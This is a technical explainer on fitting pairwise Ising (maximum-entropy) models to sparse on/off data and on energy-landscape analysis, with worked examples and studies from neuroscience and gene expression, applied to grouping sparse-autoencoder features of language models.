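Low firing rates also make the correlation between two units small for a given coupling. Two units coupled only to each other, with a coupling of 0.5, have a correlation of 0.46 if each is on half the time. If each is on for one token in a thousand, which is typical of SAE features, the same coupling gives a correlation of only about 0.006. The pair still fires together about seven times as often as by chance, but joint firings are too rare to raise the correlation much. A correlation threshold could discard many such pairs.

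### Coupling without correlation

Couplings can also hide each other's effects. Suppose the coupling is 0.5 between B and C, −0.5 between A and C, and 0.2 between A and B, and all fields are zero. The first two couplings favour patterns in which B matches C and A is the opposite of C, so A and B differ. The third favours patterns in which A and B match. No pattern can satisfy all three, which physicists call frustration. A triangle is frustrated whenever the product of its three couplings is negative.

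Each of the eight patterns has one of three energies. The two patterns that satisfy both strong couplings have an energy of −0.8. Four patterns satisfy the weak coupling and one of the strong ones, and have an energy of −0.2. The last two satisfy none of the three and have an energy of 1.2. Summing the pattern probabilities gives a 49.2% chance that A and B match. Their correlation is therefore −0.02, even though the coupling between them is positive. Once C's state is known, whether on or off, the correlation between A and B is 0.16.

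Schneidman and colleagues also found that about 40% of all triangles of cells in the retina were frustrated. In their example, two cells had a coupling of 0.13 but a correlation of −0.005. They attribute the low correlation to a third cell with couplings of 0.09 and −0.11 to the pair. But with zero fields, these three couplings alone would give a correlation of about 0.12, so the cells' low firing rates and the other seven cells in the model must explain most of the difference.

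Frustration is also likely among SAE features that divide up a single concept. Features for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday that rarely fire together would tend to have negative couplings with each other, and the product of three negative couplings is negative. Each coupling favours opposite states, but three units with only two states can't all be different. The negative fields of rare features resolve this by keeping most of them off most of the time.

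The frustrated triplet also shows that a pairwise model can produce dependence among three or more units, even though each term in its energy involves at most two. A and B look almost unrelated until we account for C, and this kind of structure is called synergy. Liardi and colleagues note that pairwise models can contain some synergy, and they cite earlier work linking it to frustration.

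## Estimating the fields and couplings

For two features, the coupling follows directly from the probabilities of the four on/off combinations. Larger sets generally have no such formula, because each correlation depends on couplings throughout the set. Researchers therefore search for the fields and couplings that make the model reproduce the measured averages.

The search usually maximizes the likelihood, which is the probability that the model assigns to the data. Its logarithm, averaged over tokens, is

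L = Σ h_i m_i + Σ J_ij m_ij − ln Z

where m_i and m_ij are the measured averages of s_i and s_i s_j. The slopes of L are differences between two averages:

∂L/∂h_i = m_i − ⟨s_i⟩

∂L/∂J_ij = m_ij − ⟨s_i s_j⟩

The angle brackets mark averages under the current model. All the slopes are zero exactly when the model matches each feature's activation rate and each pair's co-activation rate in the data. Maximizing the likelihood therefore gives the maximum-entropy model, as Broderick, Dudík and colleagues (2007) show in *Faster solutions of the inverse pairwise Ising problem*. L has only one peak, so the search can't get stuck on a lower one.

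For features A and B, the search starts with no coupling and with fields that match their firing rates. The model's average for the product of their states is then (−0.6)² = 0.36, but the measured average is 0.68. The slope is the difference, 0.32, which is positive, so the coupling must increase. Increasing it also changes the model's firing rates, so the fields must change too. The search ends at a coupling of 0.65 and fields of −0.45.

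The difficulty is that the model's averages depend on Z, a sum over 2^N patterns, and they change at every step of the search.

### Exact enumeration

With about 20 units or fewer, a computer can list every pattern. It calculates exp(−E) for each one, adds the results to get Z, and works out the exact averages. It then moves each parameter by a small multiple of its slope and repeats the calculation.

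Enumerating every pattern is manageable for 20 units, which have 1,048,576 patterns and 210 parameters. Each further unit doubles the number of patterns, and 40 units have about 1.1 trillion. *Statistical physics of large-scale neural activity with loops* (Carcamo and Lynn, 2024) puts the limit at roughly 20 neurons. Enumeration also gives the model's exact entropy, which is hard to obtain for larger models, so it is a good way to check other methods on a small set of features.

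### Boltzmann learning

Boltzmann learning uses the same search but estimates the model's averages from random samples (a Monte Carlo method). The sampler starts from any pattern, picks a unit and calculates H_i from the states of the others. It then turns the unit on with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2H_i)) and moves to another unit. After enough updates, patterns appear about as often as the model predicts. Averages over these samples replace the exact ones in the slopes.

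Roudi, Tyrcha and Hertz (2009) used this method in *The Ising Model for Neural Data* to fit up to 200 neurons from a simulated cortical network. They took 40,000 learning steps with 30,000 sampling steps each, or 1.2 billion sampling steps in total. To check the fitted couplings, they compared them with those obtained after half as many learning steps and with those fitted to half the data. The differences were small compared with the errors of the faster methods they were testing.

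Broderick and colleagues sped up fitting by reusing samples. When the parameters change slightly, old samples still give usable averages if each is weighted by exp(E_old − E_new). This becomes unreliable if the parameters move too far, because a few samples then carry nearly all the weight. They also changed one parameter at a time and skipped the many terms that are zero when neurons are silent. Together, these methods cut the time to fit 40 neurons from many days to tens of minutes.

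Sampling can also produce averages that look stable but are wrong. This can happen when the model has several groups of likely patterns separated by unlikely ones, because the sampler may stay in one group for a very long time.

A more basic problem is that rare features seldom fire together. In a Llama dictionary with 32,768 features, of which an average of 64 are active per token, the average feature is active on one token in 512. Two unrelated features with this rate should fire together about 0.11 times in 30,000 samples. Most runs of that length would contain no joint firing, so the slope for their coupling would be mostly noise. Roudi and colleagues avoided this by excluding neurons that fired in fewer than about one time bin in 100.

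### Mean-field approximations

Mean-field methods calculate the couplings directly from the measured averages, without sampling. The simplest version replaces the changing states of a unit's neighbours with their averages:

m_i = tanh(h_i + Σ J_ij m_j)

Differentiating this equation gives the couplings in terms of C, the covariance matrix of the states:

J_ij = −(C⁻¹)_ij

This is the inverse-covariance shortcut that Loh and Wainwright showed can fail for on/off units. It requires inverting one matrix, and the computing time grows as N³.

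The TAP approximation, named after Thouless, Anderson and Palmer, corrects for feedback. A unit influences its neighbours, and part of their average state is therefore an echo of the unit itself. With this correction, each coupling solves a quadratic equation:

(C⁻¹)_ij = −J_ij − 2J_ij² m_i m_j

The Sessak-Monasson approximation adds the simple mean-field coupling between two units to the exact coupling they would have as an isolated pair. It then subtracts the simple mean-field coupling for the isolated pair to avoid counting the direct link twice.

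The table shows each method's results on three isolated pairs, for which the exact answer is known. Each rare feature is on for one token in 512.

| Method | A and B | Rare pair, together 7 times as often as chance | Rare pair, never together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.65 | 0.49 | −∞ |
| Simple mean-field | 1.04 | 1.51 | −0.25 |
| TAP | 0.69 | 0.65 | no real solution |
| Sessak-Monasson | 0.65 | 0.49 | −∞ |

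The TAP equation has no real solution when two rare features fire together less than about half as often as expected by chance. This is a serious drawback for features that split one concept between them and seldom overlap. The Sessak-Monasson method is exact here only because it includes the two-unit solution.

Roudi and colleagues compared approximate methods for estimating the couplings. All of them did well for 20 neurons, but TAP and Sessak-Monasson were clearly better for 200. TAP overestimated the couplings and Sessak-Monasson underestimated them, so averaging the two worked even better. Low firing rates alone don't make the simplest method, simple mean-field, accurate. In *Statistical physics of pairwise probability models*, Roudi, Aurell and Hertz (2009) shortened the time bins so that each neuron was on less often. Simple mean-field was reasonable only for 40 neurons with the shortest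 bins they tried, 2 milliseconds.

The 2009 study of the simulated cortex also found that fitting only some of a network's neurons tends to make the couplings too large. The same could happen when researchers fit only part of an SAE dictionary.

### Pseudo-likelihood

Pseudo-likelihood avoids Z by replacing the probability of a whole pattern with the probability of each unit's state given all the others. Its input is the full list of patterns, because the averages alone are not enough. With T tokens, the objective to maximize is

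PL = −(1/T) Σ_t Σ_i ln(1 + exp(−2 s_i H_i))

where s_i and H_i take their values on token t. For each unit, this is a logistic regression that predicts its state from the states of all the others. The N regressions are linked because J_ij appears in two of them, once to predict unit i from unit j and once to predict j from i. The slope for a coupling combines both:

∂PL/∂J_ij = 2m_ij − average of (s_j tanh H_i + s_i tanh H_j)

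Here tanh H_i is the average state that the model predicts for unit i, given the states of the other units. All the averages are computed from the data, so no step requires sampling from the model.

Some researchers fit the N regressions separately, which lets them run in parallel, and then combine the two estimates for each pair. Others fit the regressions together with a single shared coupling for each pair, as Bhalla and colleagues did for SAE features.

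Sparse features also reduce the computation, because in 0/1 coding only the features that are on contribute to H_i. With 64 of 32,768 features on, calculating H_i for every feature takes about 2.1 million additions per token instead of about 1.1 billion. The couplings take up about 2 gigabytes of memory at four bytes each.

If the data come from a pairwise model, pseudo-likelihood converges to the correct couplings as the data grow. If the data contain higher-order interactions, it generally converges to a different model from the maximum-entropy one, and the fitted model's pair averages no longer match the data exactly. Sampling from the model and comparing its averages with the measured ones can reveal this mismatch. Fitting a separate regression for each feature gives two estimates of each coupling, which should differ only by sampling error under a pairwise model. A large, reliable disagreement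 between them therefore suggests that a pairwise model is inadequate.

### How much data a large dictionary needs

To keep errors under control, the number of averages to match must be much smaller than the number of units times the number of independent samples, according to *Exact minimax entropy models of large-scale neuronal activity* (Lynn, Yu and colleagues, 2024). A million tokens may be too few for a dictionary of 32,768 features, even though they give about 33 billion on/off states, or 61 for each of its 537 million pairs. Nearly all of these states are "off" and provide little information about couplings.

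Two independent features that are each active on one token in 512 should fire together on one token in 512² = 262,144, or 3.8 times in a million tokens on average. The probability that they never fire together in that sample is exp(−3.8), or about 2%.

This would be modest evidence of mutual exclusion for one pair chosen in advance, but it is very weak evidence when there are 537 million pairs. If all the features were unrelated and fired at this rate, about 12 million pairs would never fire together in a million tokens. Each would look mutually exclusive and, without a penalty, get an infinitely negative coupling.

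We expect two unrelated features to fire together 30 times in about 8 million tokens. The probability that they never do is around 10⁻¹³, so a complete absence of joint firing is convincing even among 537 million pairs. Partial exclusion is still hard to detect. Two features that fire together half as often as chance would have about 15 coincidences, but unrelated features have 15 or fewer about 0.2% of the time, which is about a million pairs.

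Positive couplings are much easier to find. Two features that fire together seven times as often as expected by chance should do so about 27 times in a million tokens, and the probability of that many coincidences by chance is roughly 10⁻¹⁴. A modest sample can therefore be enough to find groups of features that fire together, but not groups whose members exclude each other, such as the features for different days of the week.

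Firing rates also vary between features. If two features are each active on one token in 10,000, we need 3 billion tokens for them to fire together by chance 30 times on average, which is six times the text Bhalla and colleagues used to train their SAEs. All of these figures assume independent tokens, but tokens in real documents are correlated, so the actual requirement is higher.

Carcamo and Lynn avoided infinite couplings by adding one imaginary sample in which every neuron was on. If two features are each on for one token in 512 and never fire together in a million tokens, the added sample gives them a coupling of about −0.34. For rarer features, it can create strong, spurious positive couplings. Two features that are each on for 10 tokens in a million and never fire together would get a coupling of about +2.3, because the one added coincidence is 10,000 times the number expected by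 chance.

### Penalties and weak couplings

A more common remedy is regularization, which adds a penalty for large couplings. The most widely used version is the L1 penalty, or lasso. It maximizes

L − λ Σ |J_ij|

or the same expression with PL in place of L. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the likelihood version, the model's average for a pair may differ from the measured one by up to λ. The penalty sets a coupling to zero if the model can come that close without it, and shrinks the others. With λ = 0.1, the coupling between A and B falls from 0.65 to 0.45. At λ = 0.32, it is zero.

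A zero in a penalized fit therefore doesn't show that two features are conditionally independent. Their coupling may be too weak to detect with the available data. The penalty also makes the remaining couplings smaller than they would be in an unpenalized fit.

Mutual exclusion between rare features is especially easy to miss. In +1/−1 coding, two features that are each on for one token in 512 have a covariance of 0.0078 if they always fire together, but only −0.000015 if they never do. For an isolated pair, any λ above 0.000015 removes the exclusion from the fitted model, however much data there is. A slightly smaller λ would keep it, but in a sample of a million tokens it would also give a positive coupling to any pair that fires together eight or more times. About 4% of unrelated pairs do so by chance, which is some 22 million pairs in the whole dictionary.

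*High-dimensional Ising model selection using ℓ1-regularized logistic regression* (Ravikumar, Wainwright and Lafferty, 2010) proves conditions under which penalized logistic regressions find the right couplings. If each unit has at most d neighbours, the number of samples needed grows as d³ log N. With that many samples, the method finds no false couplings and recovers every true one above a minimum size, which grows with √(d log N / n) for n samples. The number of samples needed grows slowly with N, which is encouraging for large dictionaries.

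The proof has strict conditions, however. A unit's neighbours must not depend too strongly on each other, and other units must not resemble those neighbours too closely. SAE dictionaries with several near-copies of a feature probably violate both conditions. *Logistic regression and Ising networks* (2018) examines what happens when this kind of assumption fails, or when units have too many neighbours. The proof is for a model without fields, in which every unit is on half the time.

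For 32,768 units and a million samples, the theorem requires λ to be at least 0.05, even in the most favourable case. Applying this penalty directly to features that are on for only one token in 512 would remove every coupling, including those between features that always fire together. The theorem shows that the approach can work, but it doesn't provide a usable penalty for rare features.

### Choosing the penalty with IsingFit

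IsingFit, a software package for the statistical language R, chooses the penalty from the data. It runs a separate logistic regression for each unit with a range of penalties, and each penalty produces a set of neighbours with nonzero couplings. *Network analysis to identify symptoms clusters and temporal interconnections in oncology patients*, which used the package, describes how it then selects the set with the lowest extended Bayesian information criterion (EBIC):

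EBIC = −2ℓ + k ln n + 2γ k ln(N − 1)

Here ℓ is the regression's log-likelihood summed over all n samples, and k is the number of neighbours. A lower value is better. The first term falls as prediction improves, and the second adds a penalty for each neighbour, as in the ordinary Bayesian criterion. The third adds a further penalty that grows with the number of candidates, because a search through more candidates finds more accidental associations. The researcher sets γ, and R Documentation's *Network estimation using the eLasso method* gives 0.25 as the default.

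The regressions produce two estimates for every pair. By default, IsingFit keeps a coupling only if both estimates are nonzero. It then sets the coupling to their mean, according to *Major Stress-Related Symptoms During the Lockdown*, a psychological study that used the package.

Bhalla and colleagues used EBIC with γ = 0.5. With that γ, 32,768 features and a million tokens, each neighbour must raise ℓ by more than 12.1. Two features that are each on for one token in 512 but never fire together raise it by only 3.8, so EBIC would exclude their coupling. Including it would take about 3.3 million independent tokens. If two features with the same firing rates fired together 4.5 times as often as chance, a million tokens would be enough to include their coupling.

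EBIC therefore protects against the millions of accidental exclusions, but it also removes real ones when data are limited. This protection is weaker when tokens depend on each other, because the formula treats every token as an independent observation.

Some researchers use significance tests instead of penalties. *Correcting for selection bias after conditioning on a sum score* compares IsingFit with two methods that keep only the couplings that pass a test at the 1% level. That threshold is reasonable for a small network, but in a full SAE dictionary about 5 million pairs would pass even if no couplings existed, so the test would have to be far stricter.

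### Keeping only the most informative pairs

Lynn and colleagues use the minimax entropy principle to choose a small set of pairs at the start, and they match only those pairs instead of fitting every pair and then removing weak couplings.

The divergence between the data and a maximum-entropy model is the difference between their entropies. The data's entropy is fixed, so the best set of pairs is the one whose maximum-entropy model has the lowest entropy.

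Finding that set is generally impossible in practice, but it is easy if the chosen pairs form a tree, a network without loops. The reduction in entropy is then the sum of the mutual information of the chosen pairs. Mutual information is how much lower the joint entropy of two units is than it would be if they were independent, which was 0.15 bits for A and B. The best tree has the largest total. A simple algorithm finds it by starting from one unit and repeatedly adding the outside unit that shares the most information with a unit already in the tree. The two-unit formula then gives the couplings without any search.

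Lynn and colleagues applied this method to 1,485 neurons in the hippocampus of a mouse running through a virtual environment. The recording lasted 39 minutes and gave about 70,000 samples, not all of them independent. Only 9% of the roughly 1.1 million pairs of neurons shared a significant amount of information, and a few shared far more than the average.

The best tree used 1,484 pairs, about 0.1% of the total. It reduced the uncertainty about the whole population's activity by 26.2 bits, which was 14% of the independent model's entropy and over 50 times the reduction from a random tree. A few strong pairs can therefore account for a substantial amount of structure, though the other pairs may also matter. The total dependence among the neurons remained unknown, so the share of it that the tree captured was also unknown.

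Carcamo and Lynn extended the method to some networks with loops. They calculate Z by removing one unit at a time, summing over its two states. If the unit has two neighbours, the result depends on the four combinations of their states. A constant, two fields and one coupling can reproduce those four values exactly, so the remaining model is still pairwise. With three neighbours, there are eight combinations but only seven adjustable numbers, so an exact match generally also needs a term for all three neighbours together. For the same reason, an unobserved unit with three neighbours can create a higher-order interaction among them, even if every original coupling involves only two units.

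The extended method therefore builds networks that it can take apart by removing units with at most two neighbours. It starts with the most informative pair and attaches each new unit to two units that are already connected, choosing the attachment that lowers the entropy most. This doesn't guarantee the best network overall. In simulations with up to 10,000 neurons, the method found over 75% of the true couplings and captured over 98% of the information.

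Carcamo and Lynn then fitted 45 recordings of about 10,000 neurons each from the visual system of mice. Their networks used about 0.04% of the pairs and reduced the uncertainty about each neuron by 10.9% on average, compared with 0.5% for random networks of the same kind. The fitted networks also captured more information than the best trees for the same recordings. The recordings averaged only about 4,570 samples. With so few samples, selecting the strongest of about 50 million pairs favours pairs that look strong by chance, which can inflate the result.

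Loops allow frustration and synergy, which a tree can't contain. In these networks, only frustrated triplets had positive synergy, but most of the selected triplets were redundant and nearly all the couplings were positive. Almost all the couplings in the best tree for the hippocampus were also positive, although most pairs of neurons there were negatively correlated.

For SAE features, the preference for positive couplings could be even stronger. Two features that are each on for one token in 512 share about 0.02 bits of information if they always fire together, but only about 0.000006 bits if they never do, so a search for the most informative pairs would almost never select mutually exclusive ones. The limit on connections also makes it harder to find groups. Seven features for the days of the week form 21 pairs, but a tree can include at most 6 of them, and an extended network at most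 11.

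## The energy landscape and its minimum-energy states

A fitted pairwise model gives every on/off pattern an energy, and more likely patterns have lower energies. One way to find groups is to look for local minima, which are patterns whose energy rises if any single unit is flipped. The units that are on in a local minimum are a candidate group. Researchers don't have to choose the number of groups in advance or choose a measure of similarity between patterns. In sparse data, however, this method can miss groups that are obvious from the couplings.

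In the landscape metaphor, energy is height and likely patterns lie at the bottom of valleys. The landscape has too many dimensions to draw. Masuda and colleagues explain that each pattern of N units has N neighbours, one for each unit that could flip, so the patterns are the corners of an N-dimensional cube.

### An example with four units

Suppose units 1 and 2 form one group and units 3 and 4 form another. The couplings within the groups, J₁₂ and J₃₄, are both 1. The four couplings between the groups are each −0.5, and every field is −1.2.

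When all units are off, the fields contribute 4 × (−1.2) = −4.8 to the energy and the couplings contribute −1 − 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 0. When only units 1 and 2 are on, the fields cancel because two units are on and two are off. All six couplings lower the energy of this pattern, giving −1 − 1 − 4 × 0.5 = −4.0. The table covers all 16 patterns.

| Units on | Number of patterns | Energy | Probability of each |
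|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −4.8 | 0.44 |
| 1 and 2, or 3 and 4 | 2 | −4.0 | 0.20 |
| One unit | 4 | −2.4 | 0.04 |
| One unit from each group | 4 | 2.0 | 0.0005 |
| Three units | 4 | 2.4 | 0.0003 |
| All four | 1 | 4.8 | 0.00003 |

The landscape has three local minima: the all-off pattern and the two groups. Turning on any one unit from the all-off pattern gives an energy of −2.4. From either group, turning a unit off also gives −2.4, and turning on a unit outside the group gives 2.4.

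### Walking downhill

The usual way to assign an observed pattern to a minimum is to calculate how much flipping each unit would change the energy, make the flip that lowers it most, and repeat until no flip lowers it. Flipping unit i changes the energy by 2s_iH_i, so the descent doesn't require Z. All the patterns that lead to the same minimum form its basin.

In the example, a token with units 1, 2 and 3 on has an energy of 2.4. Turning unit 3 off lowers this to −4.0, so the token belongs to the first group. If only unit 1 is on, turning unit 2 on lowers the energy to −4.0, but turning unit 1 off lowers it to −4.8, so steepest descent leads to the all-off pattern. Nine of the 16 patterns end there, and three end at each group. The remaining pattern, with all four units on, has equally steep descents towards both groups.

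Basin size can mean the number of patterns in a basin or the share of the data that falls into it. The all-off basin contains nine of the 16 patterns and about 60% of the tokens, while each group's basin contains about 20%. Masuda and colleagues note that deeper minima tend to have larger basins, but this is not guaranteed.

The rule for choosing flips can change which minimum a pattern reaches. *Searching for Collective Behavior in a Large Network of Sensory Neurons* (Tkačik, Marre and colleagues, 2014) tries the units in a fixed order and accepts any flip that lowers the energy. In the four-unit example, this rule would take a token with only unit 1 active to the all-off pattern. It would take a token with only unit 2 active to the first group, because it tries turning unit 1 on before turning unit 2 off. The two units have identical parameters, so the outcomes differ only because of how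 the units are numbered.

The descent rule affects which basin a borderline pattern belongs to and can affect which minima the search finds, but it doesn't change which patterns are minima. Repeating the descent with the units in different orders would show which basin assignments are stable.

When there are too many patterns to check, researchers start from the patterns in their data, descend in energy, and record where each descent ends. This finds only the minima reachable from observed patterns, so the total number of minima may be much higher.

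### Barriers and the disconnectivity graph

Two minima may be almost the same state or very different ones. Researchers distinguish these cases by how far the energy must rise to get from one minimum to the other. Each route flips one unit at a time, and the best route is the one whose highest-energy state has the lowest energy, even if it takes more steps. The energy barrier is the difference in energy between that state and the starting minimum.

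In the example, the best route from the all-off pattern to either group passes through a pattern with one active unit, which has an energy of −2.4. The barrier is 2.4 from the all-off pattern but 1.6 from a group, because a group has a higher energy. The best route between the two groups goes through the all-off pattern and also peaks at −2.4. A route through units 1 and 3 takes the same number of steps but peaks at 2.0.

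*Energy landscape analysis of neuroimaging data* gives an algorithm for finding these routes without listing them all. It adapts Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest path on a map, replacing the distance travelled with the highest energy so far:

1. Start at one minimum and record a peak for each neighbouring pattern.
2. Settle the unsettled pattern with the lowest recorded peak.
3. For each of its unsettled neighbours, take the larger of that peak and the neighbour's own energy, and record it if it is lower than the neighbour's current peak.
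4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every pattern is settled, then start again from the next minimum.

Finding the exact energy barrier between two minima requires going through all 2^N patterns. For larger models, researchers run random simulations that start in one minimum and continue until they enter another basin. The highest energy along the way gives an estimate of the barrier, though the simulation may miss the route with the lowest peak.

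A disconnectivity graph shows all the minima and barriers as an upside-down tree. Height represents energy, and horizontal position has no meaning. Each branch hangs down to the energy of one minimum, and two branches join at the highest point of the best route between their minima. The graph for the four-unit example has three branches, with tips at −4.8, −4.0 and −4.0, which all join at −2.4.

Cutting the tree at a chosen energy merges minima separated by low barriers into larger groups. The height of the cut is arbitrary, which is also a weakness of hierarchical clustering.

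Researchers often treat barriers as a measure of how easily a system switches between states. Masuda and colleagues advise against this when many units are known to switch at once. SAE features probably behave this way, since many turn on or off from one token to the next. For them, a barrier is better treated as a measure of how unlikely the patterns between two groups are.

### How sparse codes lose their minima

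Lowering every field in the example from −1.2 to −2.2, with the couplings unchanged, reduces the energy of the all-off pattern to −8.8 and that of a single active unit to −4.4. Both groups stay at −4.0 because the fields still cancel out. Once the fields fall below −2, turning off one unit of a group lowers the energy, so neither group is a minimum any more. The all-off pattern is then the only minimum, and every token descends to it.

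The groups are still clear in the data. Each unit is on for about 1.9% of tokens. Units 1 and 2 fire together about 21 times as often as expected by chance, and units 1 and 3 about 0.06 times as often. Clustering the couplings would recover both groups, although searching for energy minima would find neither.

This follows from the conditional formula, because a pattern is a minimum only if every unit is in its more likely state given the states of all the others. When unit 2 is on and units 3 and 4 are off, unit 1 is on with probability 0.83 in the original example, but only 0.40 with the lower fields. Unit 2 being on still makes unit 1 much more likely to be on, but the probability stays below 0.5.

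This condition is very demanding for SAE features. Suppose two features are each on for one token in 512 and are coupled only to each other. Their joint pattern is a minimum only if each is on for more than half of the tokens where the other is on, which means they must fire together more than 256 times as often as they would by chance. If they fire together seven times as often as chance, which is easy to detect in a modest sample, each is on for only 1.4% of the other's tokens.

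Larger groups can meet the condition more easily, because each active member makes the others more likely to be active. Suppose every pair in a group has a coupling of 0.5, and each feature is on for one token in 512 when the others are off. The state with every feature on is then a minimum for a group of five but not for a group of four, though all five would be on together for only about one token in 72,000. Features that exclude each other, as those for different days of the week may do, are unlikely to be active in the same minimum.

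The all-off minimum can also be misleading, because it may be a pattern that almost never occurs. Suppose 32,768 independent features are each on for one token in 512. The all-off pattern is then the most likely single pattern and the only minimum, so descent from any token's pattern ends there. But its probability is only about 10⁻²⁸, and a typical token has around 64 features on.

### Which minima to trust

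Random data also produce minima, because small accidental correlations lead to small couplings. Masuda and colleagues describe a test for removing minima that are too shallow to distinguish from these. The test generates random on/off data of the same size as the real data, fits a model and records the length of the longest branch in its disconnectivity graph. A branch's length is the smallest barrier between its minimum and any other. After many repetitions, the test takes the shortest branch in the real data's graph and removes its minimum if the branch's length is less than two standard deviations above the average recorded for random data. It then recalculates the remaining branches and repeats the removal step until they all reach that threshold.

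Masuda and colleagues illustrate this with brain scans of one person, covering seven brain networks at 3,272 time points. The longest random branch averaged 0.09, and the threshold was 0.184. Two of the five original minima survived. They consider the threshold arbitrary and probably too generous, since the procedure tests several minima in turn.

Each feature in this test's random data is on half the time, which makes the data a poor baseline for sparse features. Shuffling each feature's states across tokens independently would give a fairer comparison, because it keeps the feature's firing rate but removes its correlations with other features.

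A landscape should also reappear in new data from the same source. Masuda and colleagues recommend checking whether landscapes from two sets of scans of the same person are more alike than landscapes from different people. If they aren't, the result is unreliable, even when the model fits well. The number of minima can be especially unstable. In *Energy landscape analysis of neuroimaging data*, the fronto-parietal brain network had many more minima than two other networks. The same researchers had found the opposite in an earlier dataset and could not explain the difference. An equivalent test for SAE features would be to fit separate models to two sets of documents and check whether the same groups appear.

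### Uses in brain imaging

This method has mostly been used in brain imaging, where each unit is a brain region or network. Masuda and colleagues estimate that adding one unit roughly doubles the amount of data needed for an accurate fit, so they put the practical limit at about 10 to 15 units. Researchers often pool scans from many people to get enough data, which assumes that those people's brains behave similarly.

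In one study that Masuda and colleagues describe, participants watched moving dots that looked like a rotating sphere. The direction of rotation was ambiguous and sometimes seemed to reverse. A model of seven brain regions had ten minima, which the researchers combined into three main states. Frontal regions were active in one of these states, and visual regions were active in another. People with a larger basin for the frontal state tended to see the direction reverse sooner, while those with a larger basin for the visual state tended to see the same direction for longer.

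Other studies looked at psychiatric conditions. Autistic adults and a control group had the same two main states, but the autistic adults made fewer indirect switches between them through a particular minor state. The frequency of these indirect switches tracked symptom severity closely enough to be useful for diagnosis. People with ADHD switched between basins more often overall.

These studies relate the landscape to behaviour but can't show that changing the landscape changes behaviour. A later experiment tested this with magnetic stimulation timed to the current brain state. According to Masuda and colleagues, the stimulation changed the height of a particular barrier and influenced how participants' perception switched. This is stronger evidence that the landscape captures something relevant to behaviour.

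Still, researchers may not need an energy model to find such states. Masuda and colleagues cite a comparison in which ordinary clustering of the original, unthresholded brain signals gave results about as repeatable as the energy model's.

### Collective states in the retina

Tkačik and colleagues tested the method on many more units. They recorded neurons in a salamander's retina while showing it the same 19-second film of fish and water plants 297 times. They divided the recording into 20-millisecond bins and fitted models to groups of up to 120 neurons. Their landscape came from a pairwise model with an added energy term that depends on how many neurons fire at once.

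In small groups of neurons, the all-silent pattern was the only minimum. Other minima became common above about 30 neurons, and their number grew faster than the number of neurons. The average neuron fired in only about 3% of bins, so these results fit the calculation for sparse features, in which a non-silent minimum needs support from several active units.

Groups of 100 neurons almost never gave exactly the same response twice to the same moment of the film, but the retina returned to the same basin with very high probability. The fit used no information about the film, so its basins must reflect something about the images reaching the retina. Different selections of 120 neurons from the 160 available also gave the same states.

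This is weaker evidence that the minima themselves are meaningful, because similar patterns often share a basin, and another way of grouping similar patterns might be just as repeatable. Tkačik and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know how much the states depend on the form of the model, because no one can measure the true probabilities of all the patterns.

Huang and Toyoizumi (2016), in *Clustering of neural code words revealed by a first-order phase transition*, fitted a purely pairwise model to the same recordings. With 60 neurons, about 94% of a sample of 2,000 observed patterns descended to the all-silent pattern. With 100 neurons, they found 29 minima, and the share of patterns that could reach the all-silent one fell to about 76%, so most of the data still belonged to a state that identifies no group.

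They also asked whether the minima corresponded to separate clusters of patterns. They used an approximation to estimate how many typical patterns lay at each distance from a chosen pattern, where distance is the number of neurons whose states differ. If the patterns form separate clusters, there should be a range of distances with no typical patterns. The retinal model had such gaps, which disappeared when the researchers assumed the neurons were independent.

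With enough noise, a Hopfield network, which has the same energy function, still had several local minima but no gaps between its typical patterns. This further test is therefore needed, because several minima alone do not show that the data form several groups.

### Cell classes from gene expression

Gene expression data allow a test against known categories. Sarra, Sarra and colleagues (2024), in *Maximum entropy models for patterns of gene expression*, used measurements of 500 genes in millions of mouse brain cells. They counted a gene as on in a cell if the measurement detected at least one of its messenger RNA molecules, the copies that cells use to make proteins. They took the cells in the eight largest of 34 known classes and fitted one pairwise model to all of them together, without using the class labels in the fit.

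The model had about 1,000 minima, with basins of very different sizes. Sarra and colleagues labelled each basin with the most common class among its cells. Most large basins contained mainly one class, and for several classes about 90% of the cells fell into basins with the correct label. The basins matched the classes much better than one might expect from the four-unit example with low fields, probably in part because the data are less sparse, with each gene on in about 30% of cells on average.

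The known classes came from clustering gene expression in an earlier experiment, so their agreement with the basins mainly shows that two ways of grouping similar data give similar results. Labelling about 1,000 basins with only eight classes also makes a good match easier.

One known cell class split almost evenly between two basins. Cells in the two basins differed clearly in how many genes were on and in total RNA count, so the split was not just a result of converting the counts to on/off states. Sarra and colleagues suggest that the landscape may reveal finer cell types, but say this needs testing with independent measures of cell function. The difference in total RNA could also reflect cell size or how efficiently the experiment detected RNA. For SAE features, a similar split could separate two meanings, or just tokens with many active features from tokens with few.

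Sarra and colleagues then fitted a separate pairwise model to each class and assigned new cells to the most probable class. This was about as accurate as a neural network trained for the same task. The classes could therefore be identified from how often each gene was on and how often both genes in each pair were on, whether or not each class had its own minimum.

### When a model has two nearly equal minima

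A fitted model can also have a minimum that corresponds to nothing in the data. *Neural subspaces, minimax entropy, and mean-field theory for networks of neurons* (Di Carlo, Mignacco and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in simplified models for large populations. The simplest of these models matches only the mean and variance of the total number of active neurons, using the same field for every neuron and the same coupling for every pair.

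A pairwise model fitted to recordings from the mouse hippocampus had two nearly equal minima in its free energy, which is low at likely levels of overall activity. Each minimum therefore represented a level of activity rather than a single pattern. One corresponded to near silence and the other to very high activity. The model therefore predicted that the whole population would switch between the two, but the real neurons did not.

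Suppose, for example, that in a population of 100 neurons, three are on at a time on average, with a standard deviation of 5 because activity occasionally rises to 20 or 30. With a mean of three and a single peak, this kind of model can produce a standard deviation of only about 1.9. To match the data, it has to add a second peak, with nearly all 100 neurons on in about one moment in 400. The model then has the correct mean and variance, but it predicts an event that never happens.

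Matching each neuron's firing rate separately did not solve the problem. Di Carlo and colleagues also matched the variance of weighted sums of the neurons' activity. Randomly chosen weights gave a model that was consistent but hardly better than treating the neurons as independent. Weights that captured much more of the structure produced two minima again.

The problem affects models with a few shared couplings. A model with a separate coupling for each pair has more freedom to avoid it, but shared couplings are tempting for large SAE dictionaries because they are much easier to fit. Comparing the distribution of the number of active units in the data with the same distribution in samples from the model would reveal a false second peak.

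Di Carlo and colleagues propose matching the whole distribution of a weighted sum instead of only its variance. The energy becomes

E(s) = −Σ h_i s_i + N U(φ)

where φ is the weighted sum of the units' states and U is a curve fitted to the data. A pairwise model requires U to be a parabola. Here it can take any shape, so it can make very high activity unlikely without losing the long tail of moderately high activity.

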